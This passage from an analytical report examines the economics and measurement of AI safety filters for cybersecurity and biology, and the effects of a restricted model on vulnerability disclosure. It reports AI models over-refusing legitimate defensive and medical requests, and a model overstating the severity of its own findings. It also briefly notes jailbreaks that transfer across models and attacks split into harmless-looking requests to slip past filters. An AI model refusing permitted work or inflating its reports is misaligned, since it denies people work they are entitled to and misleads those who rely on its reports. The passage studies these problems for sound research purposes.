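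Besanson argues that competition among ordinary public models doesn't erode the gain from withholding a better one. But Besanson's theoretical model has only one provider. If a rival puts an equally capable model on general sale, customers who find the public version too limited can buy the rival's model instead of applying for the restricted version. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) similarly finds that as rivals improve, chatbots with advertising in their free version can profitably show it to fewer users and on fewer queries. So competition raises σ, which makes it costly to block harmless requests, whether the aim is to sell upgrades or to improve safety.

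### If attackers can go elsewhere

A filter prevents less harm once a rival's model or an open-weight model offers the same ability. Attackers blocked by one developer can use the other model, while legitimate customers blocked by the filter still lose their answers. Anthropic already applies this reasoning in wanting Fable to help find flaws that many other models can find.

The model can include this by letting a share s of blocked attackers succeed with a substitute. The filter then prevents harm only from the others, and society compares filters by

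vBf + (1 − s)HAm.

The harm done with substitutes is the same whichever filter the developer picks, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In the original example, society still prefers the strict filter as long as s, the share of blocked attackers who would succeed anyway, is below 70%. At 80%, the strict filter costs $60,000 and the medium one $50,000. The loose filter becomes the best choice only when s reaches about 96%.

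A rival's looser filter doesn't produce such high values of s on its own. Suppose every blocked attacker tries a rival whose model is equally capable but has the loose filter. If the two filters make independent errors, the rival's filter stops 90% of these attackers, so s is only 10%. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's filters. Modifying these models is routine. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models alone, according to Xu and colleagues. With an open model, s depends on whether the model is equally capable and on how many attackers have the skill and hardware to use it.

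Like a head start, a filter gives defenders time, so it can be worthwhile even if every attacker will eventually get the ability elsewhere. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary, and urges governments and laboratories to use it before offensive capabilities become widely available.

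The argument from availability gets harder to answer when filters make the same errors, for instance because one jailbreak works on several models. Suppose that two developers each receive 1,000,000 harmless requests, that the same 100 attackers try both models, and that whatever gets past a stricter filter also gets past a looser one. The looser filter then determines how many attacks succeed. The total cost to society is:

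| | Rival strict | Rival medium | Rival loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own filter strict | $150,000 | $220,000 | $555,000 |
| Own filter medium | $220,000 | $190,000 | $525,000 |
| Own filter loose | $555,000 | $525,000 | $510,000 |

In every column, the cost is lowest when the developer matches its rival. Even a developer that cares only about society's total cost would loosen its filter if the rival's were loose, because a strict filter would then block customers without stopping any attacks. Yet society would save $360,000 if both moved from loose to strict. If errors were independent, the best response to a loose rival would be a strict filter, with a total cost of $600,000 instead of $960,000.

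An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In the current version (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates the measures it plans to take regardless of competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. The unconditional measures include classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic has also made commitments that apply only when it is confident other relevant developers are doing the same.

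In the table, a conditional promise like this could move both developers from loose to strict filters, provided each can check the other's filter, which may be difficult. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result by Fudenberg and Koh, who model two firms choosing how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. A filter's miss rate is probably easier to hide than a product launch, since outsiders can estimate it only by attacking the filter.

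OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a limited version of the argument from availability. The company may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so most ransomware attacks fall far below that threshold.

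Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Requiring OpenAI to stay stricter than its rival prevents two developers with the same rule from undercutting each other in turn, but both could still drop to just above the level of a third, careless developer. The condition on overall risk is meant to stop that, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The rule may also change, since Axios' *Openai to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it rated Astra as Critical.

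### Paying for a more accurate filter

In the analysis so far, the developer could reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. It can also reduce both by paying for a better classifier. Suppose research would produce a filter that blocks 1% of harmless requests and misses 1% of harmful ones. With σ at 0.8 and λ at 0.1, this would cut the developer's monthly cost from $31,000 to $13,000, so it would pay up to $18,000 a month for the improvement. With σ at 0.1, it would pay only up to $4,000 a month. Customers who leave easily therefore give a developer a reason to make its filter more accurate as well as to loosen it.

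The developer would still invest too little. Moving from the medium filter to the better one cuts society's cost from $170,000 to $60,000. That gain of $110,000 would justify spending six times as much as the developer is willing to spend.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The language model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving unqualified legal advice, which lead to fines and damage the firms' reputations. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Next, the firms decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers.

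With k examples of training data from the firm and n from the provider, the firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly accidents decline with more data. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's general data are less useful to a firm than data about its own business.

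The provider pays nothing for accidents in this model, but it has a reason to prevent them because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. It may still underinvest, because bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and that the provider charges subscriptions and captures half of each firm's gain. Tsoy's formulas then imply that, as long as the firms still do some safety training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the whole industry's profits. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its fee separately after the provider has invested.

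Firms tend to invest more in safety than is best for the industry's total profit. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its competitors, which benefits the agency but not the industry.

Rival providers matter much less in Tsoy's model than in the filter model. Tsoy finds that, if switching is somewhat costly, competition lowers access fees but doesn't change safety investment. A rival's offer changes how the provider and the firm divide the gain, but not how much another training example adds to it. Firms that use an open-weight model instead generally end up with less safety training in total, because they lose the provider's contribution. But Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. Without false positives, no customer leaves because of a strict filter, so the pressure that loosens filters in the filter model can't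 arise.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. This limits how far the result applies to cybersecurity filters, where one missed request could do more damage than thousands of bad chatbot answers. In the main analysis, Tsoy also assumes that the firms using the AI model bear the losses from its accidents, whereas the victim of a cyberattack usually has no relationship with the developer or its customer.

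Tsoy's extension on liability comes closer to that case. If a regulator shifts existing liability from the firms to the provider, Tsoy finds that investment doesn't change, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. Making the provider pay for harm that nobody in the supply chain paid for before increases investment, as long as safety training can prevent most of that harm. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment falls.

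## Controlled tests of what filters cost legitimate security work

The false-positive rates in the filter model above were invented. Researchers can estimate real ones by sending a model requests they know to be legitimate and counting the refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Claude refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%.

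The refusal rate was highest for system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it more difficult to attack. The models refused 43.8% of these requests, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, but none of those about reading logs. In Anthropic's later categories, malware analysis counts as benign use.

These rates may be too high because Campbell and colleagues used software that searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. A helpful answer containing the words "could be used for" would count as a refusal. Three of the researchers read a sample of 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%.

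### Security wording and claims of authorisation

To test the effect of wording, Campbell and colleagues compared requests that contained any of eleven terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", with requests that didn't. The models refused 30.5% of the first group and 11.2% of the second, a ratio of 2.72. They call the two groups equivalent in meaning, but they sorted existing requests by keyword and didn't write matched pairs. Students who used the word "exploit" may also have made riskier requests, so the ratio probably overstates the effect of the words alone.

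A further test suggests that the models refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, not just those containing certain keywords. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained security terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83.

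The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders), compared with 11.6% of other requests. The rate was 50.0% when the request also contained a security term, but judging by the published percentages, this figure comes from only about ten requests.

When Campbell and colleagues had the claims of authorisation removed, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one case, Llama refused to write a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, which the student wanted for a "cybersecurity competition try-out". It wrote the tool when the request mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge". Some of the drop could be chance, because models can answer the same request differently and the paper reports no control in which the researchers sent the refused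 requests again unchanged. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorisation may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

Other tests of such claims had mixed results. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that putting an unverifiable claim of authority before a prompt increased refusals in four small open-weight models. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no refusals in 400 simulated attacks that the prompt described as authorised penetration testing, but it had no runs without that description, so we can't tell whether the description helped. The effect of framing also varies greatly between models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which put the same biology prompts in five framings, the refusal rate varied by 5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by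 86.7 points for Amazon Nova Pro.

Even a model with good judgement should give little weight to a claim of authorisation in a prompt, because an attacker can make the same claim. The password tool would work just as well on someone else's network. This is a reason to vet accounts rather than prompts, but vetting only helps if the model and its filters then treat vetted customers differently.

Verified access may not reliably prevent refusals of legitimate security work. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack 13 Android applications in a test environment. Although their Claude agents had Anthropic's verified access for security work, Claude Opus 4.8 refused or was blocked by Anthropic's filters in 25.0% of its runs, and the newer Opus 5 in 42.4%. Of the 66 affected runs, 51 ended with the refusal or block. The researchers saw no refusals from GPT-5.5,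 GPT-5.6 Sol or the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

Writing exploits is high-risk dual-use work, so this test provides little evidence about refusals in routine defence. But this is the kind of work security professionals need vetted access to do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber as a separate model because of a similar problem.

### Refusals by newer models

The models in the competition study date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times. In newer tests, some recent models refused far more often, although the tasks were different and only partly about security.

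*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting how an environment such as a database, a command line or a game would respond to an action. Fable 5 refused 80.2% of the 1,632 tasks, Opus 5 refused 64.0%, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused about 41%. The other 16 models, including the older Opus 4.8, refused none. Anthropic's system attributed 99.4% of the refusals to its restrictions on cybersecurity content. The notices didn't identify what had triggered the block, but Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 programming tasks and only 11 of the 334 games. So the cybersecurity filter can block many requests from customers who aren't doing security work.

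The biology filters may have similar problems. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions on six of eight medical benchmarks. The highest rate was for diagnosing rare diseases from a list of symptoms. With a more neutral prompt that didn't tell it to act as a clinical support system, the model answered only 9.3% of those refused questions. Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't determine whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused the refusals.

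In both studies, refused requests didn't fall back to a less capable model because the researchers used Anthropic's programming interface, where customers have to set up the fallback themselves. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Fable 5 refused 17.4% but got 96.6% of the rest right. Opus 4.8 refused almost none and got 95.0% right. A customer with a working fallback would therefore have lost little to these false positives, while one without it would have lost every blocked answer. The loss would be larger on problems that only the stronger model can solve, or if the second model also refuses, as happened with a protein-assembly task in *Permission Denied* (2026).

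Such measurements go out of date quickly, even for the same model. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested how often 52 models refused hazardous biology questions and answered harmless ones. When they retested four models some weeks later, the refusal rate on hazardous questions had risen by 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fallen by 15 for GPT-5.5, while the share of harmless questions that the models answered had barely changed.

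### Judging a request by its content

If stated intentions are unreliable, a developer can judge a request by what the answer would do. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each request on five properties while ignoring the user's stated purpose. Two concern the potential harm, two concern the benefit to defenders, and the fifth, technical complexity, affects both.

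One of their examples is a request to review a configuration file for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The user wants the model to suggest settings that would protect against forged addresses and emails, or to report on the trade-offs if it is unsure. The ratings are:

| Property | What it measures | Rating of the DNS request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none |
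| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user were malicious | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer demonstrates | Practitioner, with about 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Quite uncommon |

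Linder and colleagues apply three sample policies to these ratings. The strictest permits only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it refuses this request. The other two use all five properties and allow it. The refusal is a false positive because the strictest policy doesn't consider that the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack.

The framework also distinguishes between requests that share most of their wording. A model that scans private code for common vulnerabilities makes a minimal contribution to an attack. It makes a meaningful contribution if it also writes exploits for what it finds, and it automates nearly the whole attack if it then finds targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them. A filter that reacts to the topic of vulnerabilities might treat all three requests alike.

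Linder and colleagues had experts rate the requests by hand, and they describe the framework as a synthesis of expert judgement, not an objective measurement. They don't settle how to automate the ratings, so it isn't yet clear how many false positives a filter based on the framework would produce. Experts also disagreed about some requests. A more serious weakness is that a filter that rates requests one at a time can't detect an attack split into small requests that each look harmless.

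Linder and colleagues suggest combining the framework with vetting by setting different policies for different levels of user verification. For example, a developer could apply a strict policy to anonymous users and a more permissive one to verified professionals. Linder and colleagues deliberately leave it to the developer to decide how much risk to accept at each level.

### Removing knowledge instead of blocking requests

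A filter leaves the dangerous ability in the model, where a jailbreak may reach it. A developer could instead leave the relevant texts out of training, which is called data filtering, but each version it sold would then need its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a way to get several such versions from a single run. Their method, GRAM, adds a set of small modules to the layers of a neural network for each sensitive domain.

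During training on virology papers, for example, GRAM switches on the virology module alongside the network's shared core. It always updates the module but the core only part of the time, so much of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. During training on general text, it always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so the core learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module for customers who shouldn't have that knowledge.

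The main test used a model with 800 million parameters and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, which needed five training runs, one for a general model and one for each domain. GRAM came close to the filtered models in both the capabilities it kept and those it removed, at a fifth of the training cost.

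They also tried to restore the removed knowledge by training each model on about half a million tokens from the missing domain. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget a domain, mostly failed because the extra training brought back much of the lost ability. A more determined attacker with more data could probably recover some of the knowledge from a GRAM or filtered model too.

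GRAM removed domains more thoroughly than data filtering when half of the training data had no labels, a realistic problem for a developer sorting through enormous amounts of text. Roland and colleagues measured what remained of a removed domain as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text in that domain equally well. The figure was 60% for GRAM and 85% for data filtering. Data filtering did worse because unlabelled virology papers went into the general training data, whereas GRAM apparently still stored much of their content in the virology module.

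A simpler method, which trains a general model first and then adds a small adapter (a LoRA) for each domain, did nearly as well as GRAM in the main test. However, its performance fell when several adapters were active at once, while GRAM's modules worked well together. A developer could therefore offer 16 combinations from one GRAM training run with four modules.

Cheap separation would make it practical for sellers to match each version to a customer's needs. A vaccine laboratory could get the virology module without the cybersecurity one. A developer could also remove the sensitive modules before releasing an open-weight model, which would give it some control over a product it can't supervise. If the public version lacked the dangerous knowledge, its filter wouldn't need such a wide safety margin against jailbreaks. But lower costs would also make it easier to split a product for purely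 commercial reasons, such as charging extra for a harmless module.

Separation wouldn't remove the need for vetting, because attackers and defenders both use the knowledge in the cybersecurity module. A public version without it might answer a volunteer maintainer's question badly instead of blocking it, and a bad answer could be harder to notice than a refusal. The ability to find flaws may also depend so heavily on general programming skill that a developer can't remove one without damaging the other. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible for such entangled abilities. Their cybersecurity data came from research papers, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could break into a system.

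It also isn't known whether the method works on the models companies sell. Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as the models grew. But they did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model gave an anomalous result on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. They haven't tested the method at frontier scale or checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

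### Customers and attackers outside the laboratory

A refusal test doesn't measure how customers respond to being blocked, so it can't be used to estimate σ, the filter model's chance that a blocked customer leaves. A student whose request is refused might rephrase it, do the work by hand, apply for vetted access or buy a competitor's model, and the competition study doesn't track these responses. Campbell and colleagues write that they compared the teams' refusal rates with their competition scores, which might have shown whether refusals hurt the defence, but they don't report the result.

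Developers also can't apply these rates directly to their whole customer base. Test designers often choose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because those are the hard cases. Even the better-calibrated detectors in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) blocked 9 to 18 of 70 such requests. *The Entanglement Wall* cautions that such figures don't estimate the rate in ordinary use. Developers can measure that rate from their own traffic.

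The competition data contain no attackers, so they can't show how many attacks the same filters prevented. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can use models without safeguards. The size of that disadvantage depends on whether those models are good enough for the attack. Marshall and colleagues found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of 398 biology questions that they thought models should refuse to answer for the general public. They scored whether the model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was accurate or would have helped anyone cause harm.

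## A natural experiment: firms with and without Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including a dozen large American ones. The launch made it possible to study what happens to real software when only some firms get a restricted model, which laboratory tests can't show. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) treats it as a natural experiment, in which an outside event rather than a researcher divides the subjects into groups. Mosk compares how many software flaws firms with and without the model disclosed, then looks at the independent researchers who search those firms' code and the attackers who exploit it.

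### How the comparison works

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm with the model published 30 vulnerabilities a month before the launch and 75 afterwards, while a firm without it went from 10 to 12. Mosk's method, difference-in-differences, compares these changes. The first firm's disclosures grew by a factor of 2.5 and the second's by 1.2, so the estimated effect is 2.5 ÷ 1.2, slightly more than a doubling. Including the second firm avoids crediting the model with everything else that changed that spring, such as better public AI tools, and comparing growth rather than post-launch totals avoids crediting it with the first firm having always been larger.

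Mosk estimates this for many firms at once with the equation

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error,

where N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products published in a month. "Access" is 1 for a firm with the model, from the month it joined, and 0 otherwise. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences between firms, the month effect absorbs whatever changed for everyone, and β is the effect of access. The two groups don't have to be alike, but the method assumes that their disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the launch.

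The 13 firms with access are Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic itself; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; the Linux Foundation; and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join. The Chinese models they could use were weaker. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models, scored 21.4.

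A second comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. They resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but some may have been among the roughly 150 organisations Anthropic admitted on 2 June. Mosk therefore ends this comparison in May, which leaves only two months after the launch.

The data cover 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 have a CVE identifier, the standard international number for a disclosed flaw. Those 720 appear only in China's national database. Mosk assigns each flaw to the firm whose product contains it, regardless of who found it. The main comparison of firms uses the six months on either side of the launch.

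### More disclosures, including serious ones

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures:

| Comparison | β | Standard error | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms (main estimate) | 0.784 | 0.206 | +119% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for an existing trend at the Glasswing firms | 0.687 | 0.208 | +99% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate effect from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | 0.235 | +63% |
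| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 | 0.199 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, pretending the launch was in April 2025 | −0.034 | 0.102 | −3% |

The standard error measures statistical uncertainty, and the true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For the main estimate, that range is an increase of 46% to 229%.

The average Glasswing firm had 29 vulnerabilities a month before the launch, so the main estimate corresponds to about 36 more. The actual average rose much further, to 116 a month, because counts rose most at the largest firms. Microsoft's count rose from about 100 a month before the launch to 592 from June to September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671. The main estimate gives every firm equal weight, so CrowdStrike, which rarely publishes a vulnerability, counts as much as Microsoft. Giving more weight to firms with many vulnerabilities raises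 the estimated increase to about 210%.

Serious flaws made up much of the increase. High-impact vulnerabilities, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm each month. Flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without a login roughly doubled. Memory errors, which AI finds easily because a crash confirms them, rose by 90%, but all other flaws together rose by at least as much. Mythos Preview therefore seems to have also helped find flaws that can't be spotted without understanding what a program is supposed to do.

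To check whether the firms were publishing flaws they already knew about, Mosk measured how long they took to publish a flaw's details after reserving a CVE identifier, which a firm typically does when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw. The median fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days didn't change. Published flaws discovered by in-house security teams also rose, from about 4 a month at the average firm before it got access to 32 afterwards.

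### How much of the rise came from Mythos

Anthropic chose partners whose software is important, so they are large firms with skilled security teams, and they might have been about to disclose more flaws anyway. Mosk found no significant difference in trend between partners and other firms before March 2026. Disclosures started to rise that month, shortly before the launch, but many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Leaving out any single firm gives an estimate between 0.691 and 0.872. Standard errors can be too small with so few treated firms, so Mosk also calculated the uncertainty in other ways. Eleven of the twelve resulting confidence intervals exclude zero.

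The Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's public models, which is a more serious problem. Claude Opus 4.6 went on sale in February, and when Mosk allows for a separate effect from that month, the Mythos effect falls to 63%. The Opus effect is 57%, although this may include some early use of Mythos in March. Much of the gap between the American and Chinese firms may therefore come from access to good models in general rather than access to Mythos.

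The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), says it is untrue that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that when Mozilla tried Mythos Preview on Firefox 150, it discovered 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed. With Opus 4.6, it had found fewer than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. This is evidence against Schneier's claim, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Glasswing participants also shared up to $100 million in usage credits, so Mosk's estimate measures the combined effect of the model and a large budget for using it.

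The comparison with non-Chinese firms avoids the problem with public models, since those firms could buy them too. The estimated increase of 40% is only weakly significant. However, the effect relative to the Chinese firms was also small in the first two months (0.24 and 0.52) and grew later, so the short window may explain much of the difference between the two estimates. Some of the 26 comparison firms may also have had Mythos from the start, which would make the estimate too low. Anthropic gave it to more than 40 further organisations at launch without naming them. Mosk counts Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, as having no access before June, but Anthropic says it had found 2,000 bugs by 22 May.

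China also has different disclosure rules. Since 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and they may not share the details with most foreign organisations. This doesn't bias the comparison if the rules stayed the same, but tightening them after the launch would have made the Glasswing firms look better. Mosk found no sign that this happened. Published vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share published through independent bodies, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, stayed at just over 60%. The authorities could still have withheld flaws that never reached a public database. Many of the 267 Chinese firms are also tiny, and limiting the group to 27 well-known ones reduces the estimated increase to about 90%.

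### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Published vulnerabilities are only some of the flaws a firm has found, and nobody knows how many remain in its software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, but Mosk's data contain no published Cloudflare vulnerabilities for April or May. A firm may need months to prepare a fix, or may repair its own online service without publishing anything.

Glasswing partners report finding far more vulnerabilities than the public record shows. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners,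 and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month at the 13 firms, or fewer than 2,000 over the same four months. The survey covers different organisations, which explains some of the gap, but the partners probably also found many flaws that they fixed quietly or hadn't yet disclosed. The 129,000 figure is reported without a count of how many the partners have fixed.

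For flaws that did become public, Mosk found no slowdown in repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and publishes the flaw once the vendor has shipped a fix. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing firms took no longer to ship fixes than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users. But these measures leave out flaws that are still waiting for a fix, where a bottleneck would appear first. They also don't measure whether fixes work, and Markovic (2026) reports in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* that a growing share turn out to be incomplete or possible to bypass.

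The backlog is easiest to see in open-source software. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes a running count on a dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted in May and Anthropic (2026) updated in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
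| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100, so the number of unpatched reports tripled. Some of the recent reports are still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Others may never need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check. But maintainers are short of labour. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

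VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is more pessimistic in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reporting only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's count against the dashboard. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 for which maintainers have released a patch. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that Anthropic has never reported to anyone. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws with a patch, which rose from 6% in May to 12% in November.

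Duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck also reads as a sign that others find the flaws first during the wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise is weak evidence of competing discoveries.

The complaints about quality are better supported. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that figure includes known flaws and ones maintainers don't plan to fix. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, examined 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Exaggerated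 reports take up time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

Firms that repair their own code do much better than open-source projects. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, and a public model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers, who receive the reports from outsiders. The volunteers' main constraint is labour, so a better model for finding flaws may not help them much. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in usage credits to organisations that help maintainers secure their software, partly by automating patches.

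### Outside researchers and their bounties

Large software firms also pay outside researchers for each valid report of a flaw, through bug bounty programmes. These researchers didn't get Mythos Preview, but from April they competed with in-house teams that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who received credit for at least one flaw in 2024, and compared them by how much of their work that year was on the Glasswing firms' code.

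After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to one who had never worked on it. Such a researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms. The chance of reporting at least one flaw in a given month didn't change, so the researchers seem to have switched to other software rather than left the market.

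The estimated 57% decline is uncertain, with a plausible range of 7% to 80%. Specialists in the Glasswing firms' code were already reporting relatively fewer flaws there during 2025, so some of the decline may predate the launch. The decline is also small in absolute terms, because most researchers rarely report anything. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work on this code, it is about one fewer flaw each every two years.

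The specialists faced new competition from other outsiders as well as in-house teams. The number of flaws that outsiders as a group reported to the Glasswing firms tripled, from 18 to 54 per firm each month. Most of the growth came from people with no credited flaw in 2024. Mosk attributes the specialists' move to the firms' use of Mythos, but newcomers, perhaps using public AI tools, may also have found some of the flaws before the specialists could.

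Mosk doesn't measure what the researchers earned, and their income could fall even if they reported as many flaws as before. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Glasswing firms pay $5,000 per flaw and other firms pay $1,000. A researcher who reports seven flaws to the first group and three to the second earns $38,000. If Mosk's percentages apply, these numbers become roughly three and seven, and the researcher earns $22,000. The loss would be smaller if the other firms paid better. Specialists might also offset it by reporting more flaws in total, and Mosk estimates that their total output increased, though the evidence is weak.

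The researchers' position has improved somewhat since the period Mosk studied. Anthropic now lets independent researchers and bug bounty hunters apply for a version of Mythos with looser safeguards.

### Attacks on the disclosed flaws

Attackers can learn from published flaws before users install the patches, so a doubling of disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk checked for this in two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one kept by the US government and one by VulnCheck.

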